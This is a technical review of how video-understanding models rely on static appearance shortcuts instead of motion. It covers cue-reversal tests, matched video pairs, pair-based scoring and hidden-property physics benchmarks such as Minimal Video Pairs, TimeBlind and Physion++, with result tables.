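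On clips from HMDB51, a common action dataset, adding the frozen person lowered the accuracy of a video network called Swin-T by about 5 percentage points compared with the striped background alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the network was using the appearance of people and objects as a cue. That is plausible, but the frozen figure could also lower accuracy by covering part of the moving one or by making the picture stranger. Counting how often the network predicted the frozen person's action would distinguish these explanations.

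Two other kinds of test clip provide clearer evidence. One keeps the moving person and replaces the background with an unrelated photograph, a generated picture or stripes. The other takes a single frame from such a clip and repeats it, which removes the motion as well. A right answer on the frozen version can come only from the appearance of the person and any objects that were cut out with them. These are the results for Swin-T on Kinetics-400, a dataset with 400 kinds of action, in per cent:

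| Training method | Ordinary clips | New background | New background, frozen | Moving and frozen person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 48.8 | 21.3 | 29.5 |
| StillMix | 73.9 | 44.1 | 5.5 | 30.8 |

The last column uses only striped backgrounds, while the two before it average over all three kinds of background, so the difference between the last column and either of those two would not isolate the effect of the frozen person.

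With standard training, the network named the right action in 18.2% of the frozen clips, compared with 0.25% for guessing, so appearance alone was often enough even without the background. The loss of 32 points on new backgrounds is harder to interpret, because a cut-out person on a random picture also looks unnatural. Li and colleagues asked three online workers per clip whether the moving parts showed the labelled action, and a majority said yes for 85% of the Kinetics clips. The clips therefore still contain the action, although confirming a suggested label is much easier than choosing one of 400.

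FAME is a training method that aims to reduce background bias by placing the moving regions of training videos on other backgrounds. In the table, it raises accuracy by 7 points on new backgrounds, but also by 3 points on frozen clips. Li and colleagues infer that part of the improvement came from relying more on how the people look. A test that changed only the background would have made the whole improvement look like reduced background bias.

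Their own method, StillMix, doesn't need anyone to specify where the cue is. They first train a network to predict actions from single frames. The frames it classifies most confidently are likely to contain strong static cues, so they blend these into training videos of other actions without changing the videos' labels. After this training, accuracy on frozen clips dropped to 5.5%, and accuracy on the clips with a frozen person was higher than with FAME. However, the test clips resemble StillMix's training videos, since both combine a still picture with a moving one. On a separate set of real videos of actions in unusual places, StillMix raised accuracy only from 60.2% to 62.5%.

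### Searching for a cue that nobody has named

A designer has to suspect a cue before building a test that reverses it. *TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for cues the model may rely on. It takes a trained model and a labelled set of videos, and looks for features visible in single frames that tend to appear when the model makes particular mistakes.

It first groups similar frames from all the videos, so that one group might consist of frames with trees and another of frames with babies. For each group and each correct label, it then computes two numbers. One is the error contribution score:

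accuracy on videos without such a frame − accuracy on videos with one.

The other is the static bias score. TROVE takes the group's frames that come from misclassified videos, repeats each frame to fill a clip, and gives the clip to the model. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answer it gave for the full video. A high score means that single frames alone were enough to produce the mistakes. TROVE adds the two scores and ranks the groups by the total.

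Nobody has a complete list of the biases in an existing model, so Varma and colleagues built models with known ones. They trained 101 models on clips of a blue circle moving north, south, east or west. In each training set they added a red background, added a red rectangle or coloured the circle red, mostly in clips where the circle moved south. For each kind of cue, at least 97% of the top ten frames TROVE returned contained the planted cue. Overall, TROVE did 28.6% better than the next-best method, which ranks frames only by how confident the model is about them. The planted cues were large and brightly coloured, and each model had only one, so real cues are probably harder to find.

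On Kinetics-400, TROVE flagged between 36 and 116 biases in each of six video models. One model, VideoCLIP-XL, was 15.4 points less accurate on clips of people sticking their tongue out when a baby was visible. Its wrong answers included "baby waking up" and "carrying baby". It also tended to answer "climbing tree" for clips of someone swinging on something near trees. TROVE flagged a mean of 134.5 biases in image models that average over frames and can't represent motion, compared with 84.5 in the video models. This difference is expected if the method detects reliance on appearance.

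The comparison is between videos that happen to contain a baby and videos that don't, and these can differ in other ways. A baby's tongue is small, for example, and may be harder to see. The static bias score helps because it measures whether the baby frame alone leads to the same wrong answer. Some of those answers may also be partly right, since a baby can stick its tongue out while someone carries it, but the dataset accepts only one label. TROVE is most useful as a source of hypotheses, which a designer could test by filming the same action with and without the baby.

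Varma and colleagues tested whether knowing the biases could improve accuracy. When a video contained a frame from one of the 20 top-ranked groups, they replaced the standard text descriptions of the actions with descriptions tuned for that group, without changing the model. On these videos, VideoCLIP-XL had the right label among its top five 86.7% of the time, up from 82.2%. For the labels that the biases affected most, the figure rose from 51.7% to 94.4%.

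### When motion is hard to read

A model trained on data with a perfect shortcut does not always use it. In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (September 2026), Xu, Zeng and Paisley trained small models to predict a sound from a video. In one experiment, a handwritten digit started at a random position and moved in one of eight directions, and the direction alone determined the sound. In training, each direction always had its own colour, so a model could predict the sound from either the colour or the motion. In the test clips, the colour was random, so it conflicted with the motion seven times out of eight, and a model that used only colour would score 12.5%, the same as guessing.

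When the digit moved a long way across a clean picture, the model scored 100% on the recoloured clips, so it had learned to follow the motion. Xu and colleagues then cut the distance by about two thirds and added noise to every frame. The model still scored 100% on ordinary test clips, where colour and direction matched, but only 21% on recoloured ones.

A model could still detect the motion in the harder clips. The researchers trained a second model on them with an extra penalty whenever recolouring a clip changed its prediction, and it scored 99.5%. So the first model failed because colour was easier to learn. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' findings on feature availability in still images.

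The distance an object moves doesn't reliably predict how easy its motion is to learn. In a related experiment, a blurry blob replaced the digit and also travelled a long way, yet accuracy fell to 52% when the colours were random. A third experiment is more convincing because Xu and colleagues set the strength of the real signal directly, instead of inferring from the model's failure that the signal was hard to read. They did this by using simple lists of numbers in place of video. With the weakest signal, the error on test items with a random cue was 263 times the error on ordinary ones. This ratio fell smoothly to 2.7 as the signal got stronger.

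In the same artificial data, longer training increased the model's reliance on the cue when the cue was right in every training example, but almost eliminated that reliance when the cue did not match the answer in 5% of them. The network trained on Waterbirds kept relying on the background despite a similar share of exceptions, perhaps because the total number of exceptions was so small. Xu and colleagues generated their training examples as they went, so a long run would have included tens of thousands of exceptions.

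They also tried the approach on MMAudio, an existing model that generates sound for silent videos. Rotating the colours of 24 real videos changed the type of sound it produced in 54% of cases, compared with 22% for a barely visible change in brightness. The sound changed more often, in 65% of cases, when random noise altered the picture by the same amount as the colour rotation. The model was sensitive to disturbances in general, so the experiment doesn't show that it relied on colour. The same noise control would help in other tests that edit real clips, such as those that put cut-out people on new backgrounds, where the edit also changes much more than the cue.

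### Colour against shape in generated video

The video a model generates can show which cue the model uses. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators on simulated two-dimensional clips of simple shapes moving according to the laws of mechanics. They gave a generator the opening frames of a clip and had it generate the rest.

To compare two attributes, they paired them in training and broke the pairing in the test. For example, they trained a generator on red balls and blue squares moving at constant speed, then gave it the opening frames of a clip with a red square. The correct continuation is a red square that keeps moving. Instead, the generator could turn the square into a ball right after the frames it had been given. It kept the colour and changed the shape to match, so colour had more influence than shape over which training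 examples it imitated. Comparing colour, size, speed and shape in pairs in this way produced the ranking

colour > size > velocity > shape.

Kang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why objects in generated videos so often change shape.

In this test, a correct video preserves both colour and shape, whereas the tower test has one right answer and one false cue. The test shows which attribute the generator fails to preserve when no training example has the same combination. The ranking may also depend on the values chosen. Red and blue are about as different as colours get, and if the colours were more alike and the sizes very different, the generator might preserve size instead of colour.

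Kang and colleagues interpret these errors as the model copying the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. In another example, they trained a generator on clips of fast balls and mirrored the clips, so that the training data included fast motion in both directions. Given a slow ball, the generator could show it reversing direction with nothing in its path.

Larger models and more data helped only with some kinds of test. The researchers trained models with 22.5 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million clips of each of three scenarios: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. They measured the difference between the speed of the balls in the generated video and the speed that the laws of mechanics require. For the ball at constant speed, these were some of the errors:

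| Model and training clips | Sizes and speeds within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 30,000 | 0.022 | |
| Medium, 30,000 | | 0.433 |
| Medium, 300,000 | | 0.328 |
| Medium, 3 million | | 0.358 |
| Largest of the three, 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 |

Within the training range, the largest model's error was close to 0.010, the error that measuring speeds gives even for a perfect video. Outside the range, its error was about 35 times as large as inside it, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced it consistently. A still larger model with 456 million parameters did no better. On an ordinary test set of new clips from the training range, the generator would have appeared to have learned the law of motion.

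Xu and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale, with one model relying on the shortcut just as much as another that had 400 times fewer parameters. If the cue is always right in the training data, training doesn't discourage a larger model from using it any more than a small one. All of these models learned from narrow artificial datasets, so the results don't show what happens when a generator trains on a wide range of real video, where many of the pairings would not always hold.

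Kang and colleagues got different results with new combinations of familiar objects. They made clips in which a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and other balls, fell and collided. There are 70 possible combinations, and they kept 10 for testing. When they increased the training data from 6 combinations and 600,000 clips to 60 combinations and 6 million clips, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong to human judges fell from 67% to 10%. The larger set had more variety as well as more clips, so the number of clips alone may not explain the improvement.

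## Near-identical videos with different answers

A matched pair is two nearly identical videos with the same question but different right answers. For example, a person might shake a cup in one clip and hold it still in the other, in the same room. A rule that uses only what the clips share gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. A matched pair therefore covers every cue the clips share, including cues nobody has noticed, while a cue-reversal test covers only the cue its designer thought of. The clips usually differ in a movement, but they can also differ in a hidden property such as an object's mass.

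### Scoring by the pair

Item accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when each video counts separately. Pair accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which it gets both videos right. Suppose every question has two options. A model that guesses independently on each video gets 50% of the items and 50% × 50% = 25% of the pairs. A rule that gives both videos in a pair the same answer also gets 50% of the items, because it is right about exactly one video in each pair, but it gets none of the pairs.

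For any other model, let *B* be the share of pairs with both answers right, *S* the share with one right and *W* the share with both wrong. Item accuracy is then

*a* = *B* + *S*/2, and since *B* + *S* + *W* = 1, it follows that *B* = 2*a* − 1 + *W*.

*W* is at least 0 and at most 1 − *a*, so for any *a* of 50% or more, pair accuracy lies between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. A model with an item accuracy of 70% can have any pair accuracy from 40% to 70%:

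| What the model does | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 40% of pairs, answers both videos alike in the rest | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Makes errors independently on each video | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Knows 40% of pairs, guesses in the rest | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Always tells the videos apart, but swaps the answers in 30% of pairs | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The pair score adds information about how a model's errors are distributed across pairs. When a question has two options, a model that gets exactly one video in a pair right has given the same answer to both. The share of pairs where this happens is *S* = 2(*a* − *B*), where *a* is the accuracy on individual videos and *B* is the pair score. Independent guessing produces twice as many of these pairs as pairs with both answers wrong. A much higher ratio means that the model tends to treat the two videos alike.

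Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, describe pairs in terms of features, the numbers into which a model converts a video. Let *c* be the average of the two videos' features and *d* half the difference, so that the first video has features *c* + *d* and the second has *c* − *d*. Assume the model answers yes when a weighted sum of the features is above zero, and write *C* and *D* for the contributions of *c* and *d* to that sum. The sums for the two videos are *C* + *D* and *C* − *D*. If the right answers are yes and then no, the model gets both right only when

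*D* > |*C*|.

*C* contains everything the videos share. It pushes both answers in the same direction, so it can't help the model answer both videos correctly and may make that harder. This is an approximation, because real models are not linear.

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect in a real model, which they built by joining a small language model to V-JEPA, a video encoder from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They trained the combined model on captions and ordinary questions, then changed the timing of clips so that the right answer to a question about speed also changed. The model gave the same answer to both versions 89% of the time. A simple classifier predicted the right answer from the encoder's features with 87% accuracy, so the features contained the information needed to answer, but the combined model didn't use it.

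### Minimal Video Pairs

In June 2025, Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, released about 55,000 multiple-choice questions on physical events. Every question has a partner with the same wording, a similar video and the opposite answer. The videos come from nine existing datasets, including *Vinoground* (2024), an earlier paired test in which the two captions use the same words in a different order. The dataset's information page, *minimal_video_pairs*, gives these counts:

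| Part | Source datasets | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Robots moving objects | Language Table | 25,796 |
| People handling objects | Perception Test, Something-Something v2 | 14,046 |
| Intuitive physics and collisions | IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP, CLEVRER | 12,220 |
| Temporal reasoning | STAR, Vinoground | 2,766 |

A single robot dataset supplies 47% of the questions, so a plain average would depend heavily on how a model handles one kind of scene. A smaller version of the benchmark reduces that share to 11%.

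The researchers paired the videos automatically, according to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, a public ranking run by Meta's AI research group. Automation makes a benchmark of this size practical, but software that judges two clips to be alike can miss a difference. For example, if the question is which way a robot arm pushes a block, the first frame may already reveal the answer, because an arm that pushes left has to start on the block's right. A difference is a problem when it accompanies the same answer in many pairs. Differences that vary at random, such as lighting, are harmless because a rule based on them would do no better than guessing. Designers can check for problematic differences by giving a model one frame from each video and counting a pair as correct only if both answers are right. On two-option questions, a score clearly above the 25% expected from random guessing would mean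 that still frames reveal the answers.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. Krojer and colleagues report scores of 40.2% for the best open-source model, 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing. How many pairs the model could distinguish depends on how it answered the others. If it guessed independently on each of those videos, it could distinguish about 20% of the pairs and got the rest of its score by luck, but if it gave both videos the same answer whenever it didn't know, it could distinguish about 40%, because matching answers never earn credit.

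Scoring by pairs also makes the human score look lower. People who answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, with errors falling at random, would get both questions right in 92.9% of pairs. Some drop is therefore normal and isn't in itself evidence of a shortcut.

The pair rule also works without a language model. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) changes the task to judging whether an event is physically plausible, which a small classifier can do from a video encoder's features. A pair still counts as correct only if both judgements are right.

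By late 2026, small open models had narrowed the gap. Kim and colleagues tested several on the benchmark with the same 32-frame procedure:

| Model | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA-LM, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters | 58.1% |
| PLM-8B | 49.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38.8% |

The best of these scores is 34.8 points below the human score, down from a gap of 52.7 points in 2025. Kim and colleagues quote scores of 44.5% and 43.2% for Meta's own language-model versions of V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, although Meta trained them on far more data.

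About 6% of the training examples for V-JEPA-LM were questions whose answers follow from an edit to a clip, such as playing it backwards, mirroring it or changing its speed. To compare ways of choosing these examples, Kim and colleagues trained one model on at most one version of each scene and another on versions of the same scene with different answers. On pairs with speed ratios absent from training, the model trained on single versions got both videos right 84.4% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model trained on matched versions. Training on matched pairs therefore seems to help a model use the difference between the two videos.

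Some of the gain on Minimal Video Pairs may come from familiarity with the source datasets, since the benchmark and the edited training examples both use clips from Something-Something v2 and CLEVRER. The models in the table are also small, so their scores don't indicate how well the largest commercial models would do.

### The same frames in reverse

Playing a video backwards produces a pair of clips with almost no accidental differences. *RTime-QA* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build a benchmark. For example, a clip of someone tying a shoelace becomes a clip of someone untying it. Models receive the same 32 frames for both clips, in opposite orders, so only the order can determine the answer. The latest version of the paper tests models released up to September 2026.

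The benchmark has 8,420 questions on 639 videos and their reversals. Each question has four options: the right answer for the forward video, the right answer for the reversed one, and two that are wrong for both. Guessing therefore gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the open models, with parts of the input missing or scrambled:

| Input | Forward videos | Reversed videos | Pairs |
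|---|---|---|---|
| No frames | 51.5% | 30.4% | 1.1% |
| First and last frame | 55.7% | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| 32 shuffled frames | 41.0% | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| 32 frames in order | 86.5% | 75.6% | 66.8% |

Without any frames, the model got about half of the forward questions right, twice the rate expected from guessing, because it could choose the more common event. On an unpaired benchmark, this would look like a serious text shortcut. Here the same choice is wrong for the reversed video, so the pair score is close to zero. VideoLLaMA3-7B shows the same pattern with all 32 frames, giving the same answer to both videos on 92.5% of the questions. Its pair accuracy was 1.5%, well below guessing.

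The four commercial models did much better, getting between 90.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the pairs right. They had an advantage over the open models, which got one question at a time. Liu and colleagues sent the commercial models all the questions on a video together, and the options of one question may contain hints about another.

The first and last frames are enough to answer some of these questions. For example, an open suitcase followed by a closed one suggests packing. Liu and colleagues therefore selected 428 harder questions that depend on what happens in between. On these, the commercial models answered both questions correctly in 55.6% to 64.5% of the pairs. They answered at least 93.5% of the forward questions correctly, but only 60.7% to 67.8% of the reversed ones.

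Selection explains part of this drop. The researchers kept only pairs that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had failed with less information, which would lower those two models' scores. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, whose answers were not used to choose the 428 questions, scored 61.7% and 64.0%. The imbalance between forward and reversed videos suggests that the models often default to the usual direction of an event when the evidence is hard to follow. Reversed movements may also look slightly unnatural, which would make them harder to recognise. To limit this, three annotators per video rejected reversals that showed something unrealistic, such as objects defying gravity.

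Reversal is also limited to events that make sense in both directions, and it can't produce a pair in which someone presses a button gently in one clip and forcefully in the other.

### TimeBlind

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of differences between paired videos. OpenAI's GPT-5 first wrote pairs of descriptions that differ in a single respect, such as a girl who gradually speeds up in a park and one who gradually slows down. The researchers then filmed the clips (58%), cut them from internet videos (24%) or made them in a simulator (18%). Two annotators reviewed each pair and had to agree that the objects and setting were the same, that only the intended factor differed, and that the questions were clear and correctly answered. This review directly addresses the problem of accidental differences, but it took 62 hours for 600 pairs, about 2% as many as Minimal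 Video Pairs contains.

Each pair comes with two questions, for example whether the girl speeds up and whether she slows down. The right answer to each question changes between the videos, which gives four answers to score. Li and colleagues report four measures:

| Measure | What has to be right | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One answer | 50% |
| Video accuracy | Both questions about one video | 25% |
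| Question accuracy | One question about both videos | 25% |
| Instance accuracy | All four answers | 6.25% |

Question accuracy is the same as pair accuracy. Video accuracy is much easier to achieve with a shortcut. A model that always interprets the girl as speeding up will answer yes to the first question and no to the second for both clips. It gets both questions right for one of the two videos, so its video accuracy is 50%, but its question accuracy is zero. All the models that Li and colleagues tested had higher video accuracy than question accuracy, as one would expect if they tend to interpret both clips the same way.

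Gemini 3 Pro had the highest instance accuracy, 48.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 46.3%. People scored 98.2%. The researchers gave the four questions of an instance to different people, so neither people nor models could compare the two clips.

The published accuracy and pair scores are enough to work out how often each model gave the same answer to both videos:

| Model | Accuracy | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
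|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 37.6% | 3.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 41.0% | 55.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 38.1% | 57.6% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8% | 18.1% | 79.4% | 2.5% |

LLaVA-Video-7B scored above chance on single questions but below chance on pairs. It gave the same answer to both videos about 32 times as often as it got both wrong. Independent guessing would give a ratio of two, and even Gemini 3 Pro had a ratio of about four. Li and colleagues conclude that high scores on single questions often come from shortcuts. The ratios fit that conclusion, but a model will also give both videos the same answer if it can't detect the difference between them.

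The models had the most trouble judging how an event happens. GPT-5 got 58.3% of instances right when the clips showed different events, such as opening and closing, but got 32.4% right when they differed in an attribute such as speed or force.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could solve the pairs without seeing the full video in order. GPT-5 solved 14.8% of the pairs with one random frame, 9.4% with no video and 10.7% with the frames shuffled. All three are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that still frames and wording reveal little about the answers.

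### Differences that fall between the frames

When two videos are very similar, the small difference between them may be lost before it reaches the model. In the main TimeBlind test, models received one frame per second. The clips last 8.5 seconds on average, so most models saw about eight or nine images. If someone shakes a cup exactly twice a second, the cup is in the same place in every image. The person then appears to be holding it still, and a model could answer correctly for both clips only by luck.

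Li and colleagues repeated the test with more frames. These are the instance accuracies:

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 per second | 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

Missing frames lowered some models' scores by several points. The models also seem to have difficulty using extra frames, since every model did worse at ten frames per second than at five. On a random 30% of the benchmark, more time to reason raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 50.0% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 25.6% to 36.1%.

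The best result, 56.2%, is 42 points below the human score. The developers of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller. The results on reversed videos suggest it could be much smaller for changes that are easy to see in a few frames.

To build their benchmark, Liu and colleagues described each event as four stages and used a second model to check that every stage was visible in the 32 sampled frames that the tested models would receive. Missing frames therefore can't explain a model's failure on those pairs. The same check would be hard to apply to a difference in speed or force, which may not be visible in any one frame.

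### Changing the caption instead of the video

An easier method is to keep one video and edit the text. *Rethinking Video-Text Understanding* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this in Feint6K, a dataset for testing models that match videos with captions. In the usual test, a model has to find a video's caption among the captions of other videos. If only one caption mentions a football, the model can choose correctly just by recognising the ball in the video.

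Forty annotators rewrote the correct captions for 6,243 videos from two existing datasets, changing the action but keeping the objects. The new action had to be plausible in the setting but absent from the video. A model then had to choose the correct caption from six, which might, for example, describe a man kicking, catching or throwing a football on a field. Ma and colleagues call the task "retrieval from counterfactually augmented data", or RCAD.

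InternVideo, a leading model at the time, ranked the right caption first 87.9% of the time in the ordinary task. On Feint6K, its accuracy was about 30 points lower and 38.6 points below human accuracy. The ordinary task was still much easier when it also offered only six captions, so the number of captions doesn't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues trace the failure to how these models are trained. The model learns to score a video as more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the same batch. Those captions usually mention different objects, so the model can do well without learning much about actions. The similarity score moved more when the researchers changed an object word in a caption than when they changed an action word.

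Editing the caption keeps the objects the same, as a matched pair of videos does, but it changes the wording. The original caption is always the right answer, so a model could score higher by picking the caption that sounds most natural. In a matched pair, each answer is right for one of the videos, so preferring one wording doesn't help. Text cues in the captions don't undermine the result for InternVideo, since they could only have raised the model's score.

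Whether a model can tell that a caption has been edited matters more when the model has trained on edited captions. Ma and colleagues used a language model to write captions with changed actions and added them to the training data as wrong answers. Accuracy on Feint6K improved. The models may have learned more about actions, as the researchers argue, but they may also have learned to recognise edited captions.

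## Outcomes that appearance cannot settle

In most of the matched pairs described so far, the two videos differ in a movement, and the question is about that movement. In a stricter test, the model must predict what will happen after the video stops, and the outcome depends on a hidden property such as mass or friction. For example, a falling domino may be about to hit a second one, which will topple onto a mat if it is light but may stay upright if it is heavy. If the two scenes look alike when the video stops, a model can tell them apart only by working out the second domino's mass from how it moved earlier.

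### Why appearance alone gets 50%

Let *a* be everything a still frame shows, and let *q*(*a*) be the share of test items with that appearance for which the right answer is yes. The best rule that reads only appearance picks the likelier answer each time. Its expected accuracy is the average, over all items, of

max(*q*(*a*), 1 − *q*(*a*)).

If *q*(*a*) is 50% for every appearance, this average is 50%, and neither more training data nor a larger network can raise it. The balance has to hold for each appearance separately. If half the answers are yes, but the answer is always yes for red objects and always no for blue ones, a rule based on colour alone scores 100%. Matched pairs ensure this balance because each appearance occurs once with each answer.

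Now suppose the hidden property has two possible values that lead to different outcomes. A model that infers the right value from earlier motion with reliability *r*, and knows what follows from each value, scores *r*. Most models will also make mistakes about what follows. If they get that step right with probability *s*, independently of the first step, their accuracy is

*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

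The second term covers the items in which two mistakes cancel out. If *r* and *s* are both 80%, the score is only 68%, so inference can be fairly good even when the score is modest.

### The object contact task

Tung, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Physion++*, built a benchmark on this principle with a physics simulator. Every video stops before the outcome, and the question is always whether a red object will hit a yellow one if the motion continues. They call this object contact prediction. Nine scenarios cover four hidden properties:

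| Property | What reveals it | What the model has to predict | Curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | A marked domino hits another or is hit | Whether a red domino falls on a yellow mat | Yes |
| Mass | A jet of water pushes an object | Whether the jet moves the object into or out of the yellow object's way | Yes |
| Mass | A rolling ball hits an object | Whether the ball knocks the object out of the yellow object's path | Yes |
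| Elasticity | An object bounces off a wall | Whether its next rebound lands on the mat | Yes |
| Elasticity | An object bounces along a platform | Whether it gets past a wall to the mat | No |
| Friction | An object slides down a ramp | Whether it reaches the yellow object | No |
| Friction | An object slides across the floor | Whether it stops where the yellow object will fall | Yes |
| Friction | A piece of cloth slides down a ramp | Whether it lands on the mat | No |
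| Deformability | An object lands on a hanging cloth | Whether the next object sinks in or rolls off | Yes |

Each video starts with an inference phase, which shows the object in action. In six scenarios, this leaves the objects in the wrong place for a second event, as when the dominoes have all fallen. A curtain therefore hides the objects while they are moved to a new starting arrangement, then opens again. The training videos include such curtains, so models can learn that objects keep their properties while out of sight. In the prediction phase, the two objects in question flash red and yellow, the scene moves for a short time, and the video stops.

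To make a matched pair, Tung and colleagues fixed the arrangement at the start of the prediction phase and reran the simulation with up to five random values of the hidden property. They kept the arrangement if one run ended in contact and another did not. This gave 96 pairs, or 192 videos, for each property. The prediction phases of the two videos in a pair begin with identical frames.

At least in the scenarios with two layouts, predicting the outcome requires knowing the layout as well as the object's property. In one platform layout, only a bouncy object can clear a low wall and reach the mat. In the other, the wall is tall but has a slot at the bottom, so a bouncy object hits the wall and a less bouncy one slides through. Always predicting that bouncy objects will reach the mat is therefore correct only in the first layout.

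### Three versions of each video

The researchers first trained each model on 2,000 unlabelled videos per property to predict how scenes develop. They then trained a readout on 192 labelled videos per property to turn the model's features into a yes-or-no answer. They did this separately for three versions of the videos.

A second version of the test leaves out the opening frames, in which the object first interacts with something. The remaining frames should reveal little about the hidden property, so a model's score on this version measures how well it does without inferring that property. The increase in score on the standard version, described above, measures how much the model uses the opening frames.

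A third version continues until the red object has hit or missed the yellow one, so it requires no prediction. It checks whether the model's features and the readout can register a contact at all. If they can't, a low score on the standard version can't be used to judge whether the model captures hidden properties.

These are the average accuracies over the four properties, in per cent, for five of the seven models:

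| Model | Standard | Without the revealing motion | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD, which generates future frames | 54.3 | 54.3 | 59.9 |
| DeiT, an image network with a predictor added | 55.4 | 54.1 | 63.9 |
| ALOE, which represents scenes as objects | 53.4 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| SlotFormer, which also represents scenes as objects | 56.7 | 56.2 | 65.1 |
| DPI-Net, which receives exact 3D positions | 60.2 | 57.5 | 92.2 |

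A model that guesses independently on 192 videos has an expected score of 50% on a single property, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/192), or 3.6 percentage points. About 95% of such scores lie within 1.96 standard deviations of 50%, so a score has to exceed about 57% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The videos come in pairs, though, so a model's results on them may not be independent. A model that gives both videos in every pair the same answer always scores exactly 50%. A model that always gives them opposite answers, but guesses which answer goes with which video, makes only 96 guesses and would need to score about 60% to be distinguishable from chance.

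Tung and colleagues also report the best test score from any pass through the readout's training data, which favours lucky results. The best of ten independent guessing runs would average about 55.6%. Successive passes give similar results, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could explain much of the gap between these averages and 50%.

Comparing the scores on the first two versions is more informative than either score alone. Six of the seven models worked from images, and their largest gain from the revealing motion on any property was 3.7 points, or about seven of 192 videos. Tung and colleagues conclude that these models were not using the hidden properties.

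The scores support that conclusion more strongly for mass than for friction. In the third version, which showed the outcome, the six models still scored only between 53.6% and 58.3% on the friction videos. They could barely report a contact that had already happened, so we can learn almost nothing about inference from their standard scores on friction. On the mass videos, five of the six scored between 60% and 70% when shown the outcome, yet none gained more than 1.6 points from seeing how the object had moved earlier.

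The researchers also trained the readouts of four models to estimate the property as well as answer the question. Contact accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points, which they interpret as a sign that the models had no access to the property. The accuracy of the property estimates would have been more direct evidence.

### Knowing the property and predicting the outcome

DPI-Net was more accurate on the mass videos with the revealing motion (75.9%) than without it (60.1%), but it did not have to infer mass to achieve this gain. According to the supplement to *Physion++*, the researchers gave DPI-Net the true property values in the standard condition, which included the motion, and replaced them with zeros in the other. The 15.8-point difference therefore shows how much it helps to know the mass, although the main text suggests that DPI-Net may have learned to infer it.

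The true values did not improve results for friction or elasticity, where DPI-Net scored 52.5% and 52.1%. It had a perfect *r*, in the notation above, but still scored close to chance, so it must have failed at the second step. A model that works from video has to get both steps right.

People find the task hard too. Tung and colleagues showed 200 participants 32 videos each, never both from the same pair, and average accuracy was 60%. If people were equally reliable at both steps, they would be about 72% accurate at each. But they saw only the standard version, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their 10-point advantage over guessing came from the inference phase. The models' answers also correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.12 or less, compared with 0.37 between two halves of the human group.

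*ComPhy* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) had already separated the two steps more clearly, by putting the motion that reveals an object's hidden properties in different videos. Each of its 12,000 sets has a five-second target video and four two-second reference videos, in which some of the same objects meet from different starting positions. An object is either heavy or light, and its electric charge is positive, negative or zero. If two objects repel each other in a reference video, they carry the same charge and will also repel each other in the target video.

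An object keeps its properties within a set, but a red cube that is heavy in one set may be light in another. Chen and colleagues considered rules such as making every red object heavy, but rejected them because a model could then memorise the colours. Some questions are about facts, such as which of two objects is heavier. Others ask what will happen next, or what would happen if an object had a different mass or charge. For these, the model judges each option true or false, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

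| System | Facts | What happens next | What would happen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 39.0% | 57.9% | 55.7% |
| ALOE, target video only | 54.3% | 65.9% | 65.4% |
| ALOE, with reference videos | 57.7% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| CPL | 80.5% | 75.3% | 68.3% |
| CPL, given the true properties and visible attributes | 100% | 87.6% | 74.0% |
| People | 90.6% | 88.0% | 80.0% |

ComPhy does not balance the answers for each appearance, so a model can beat 50% by extrapolating the visible motion or using cues in the question's wording. The effect of adding the reference videos is better evidence of whether a model infers hidden properties. For ALOE, that effect was only two to three points. Another model, MAC, did slightly worse on factual questions with the reference videos than without them.

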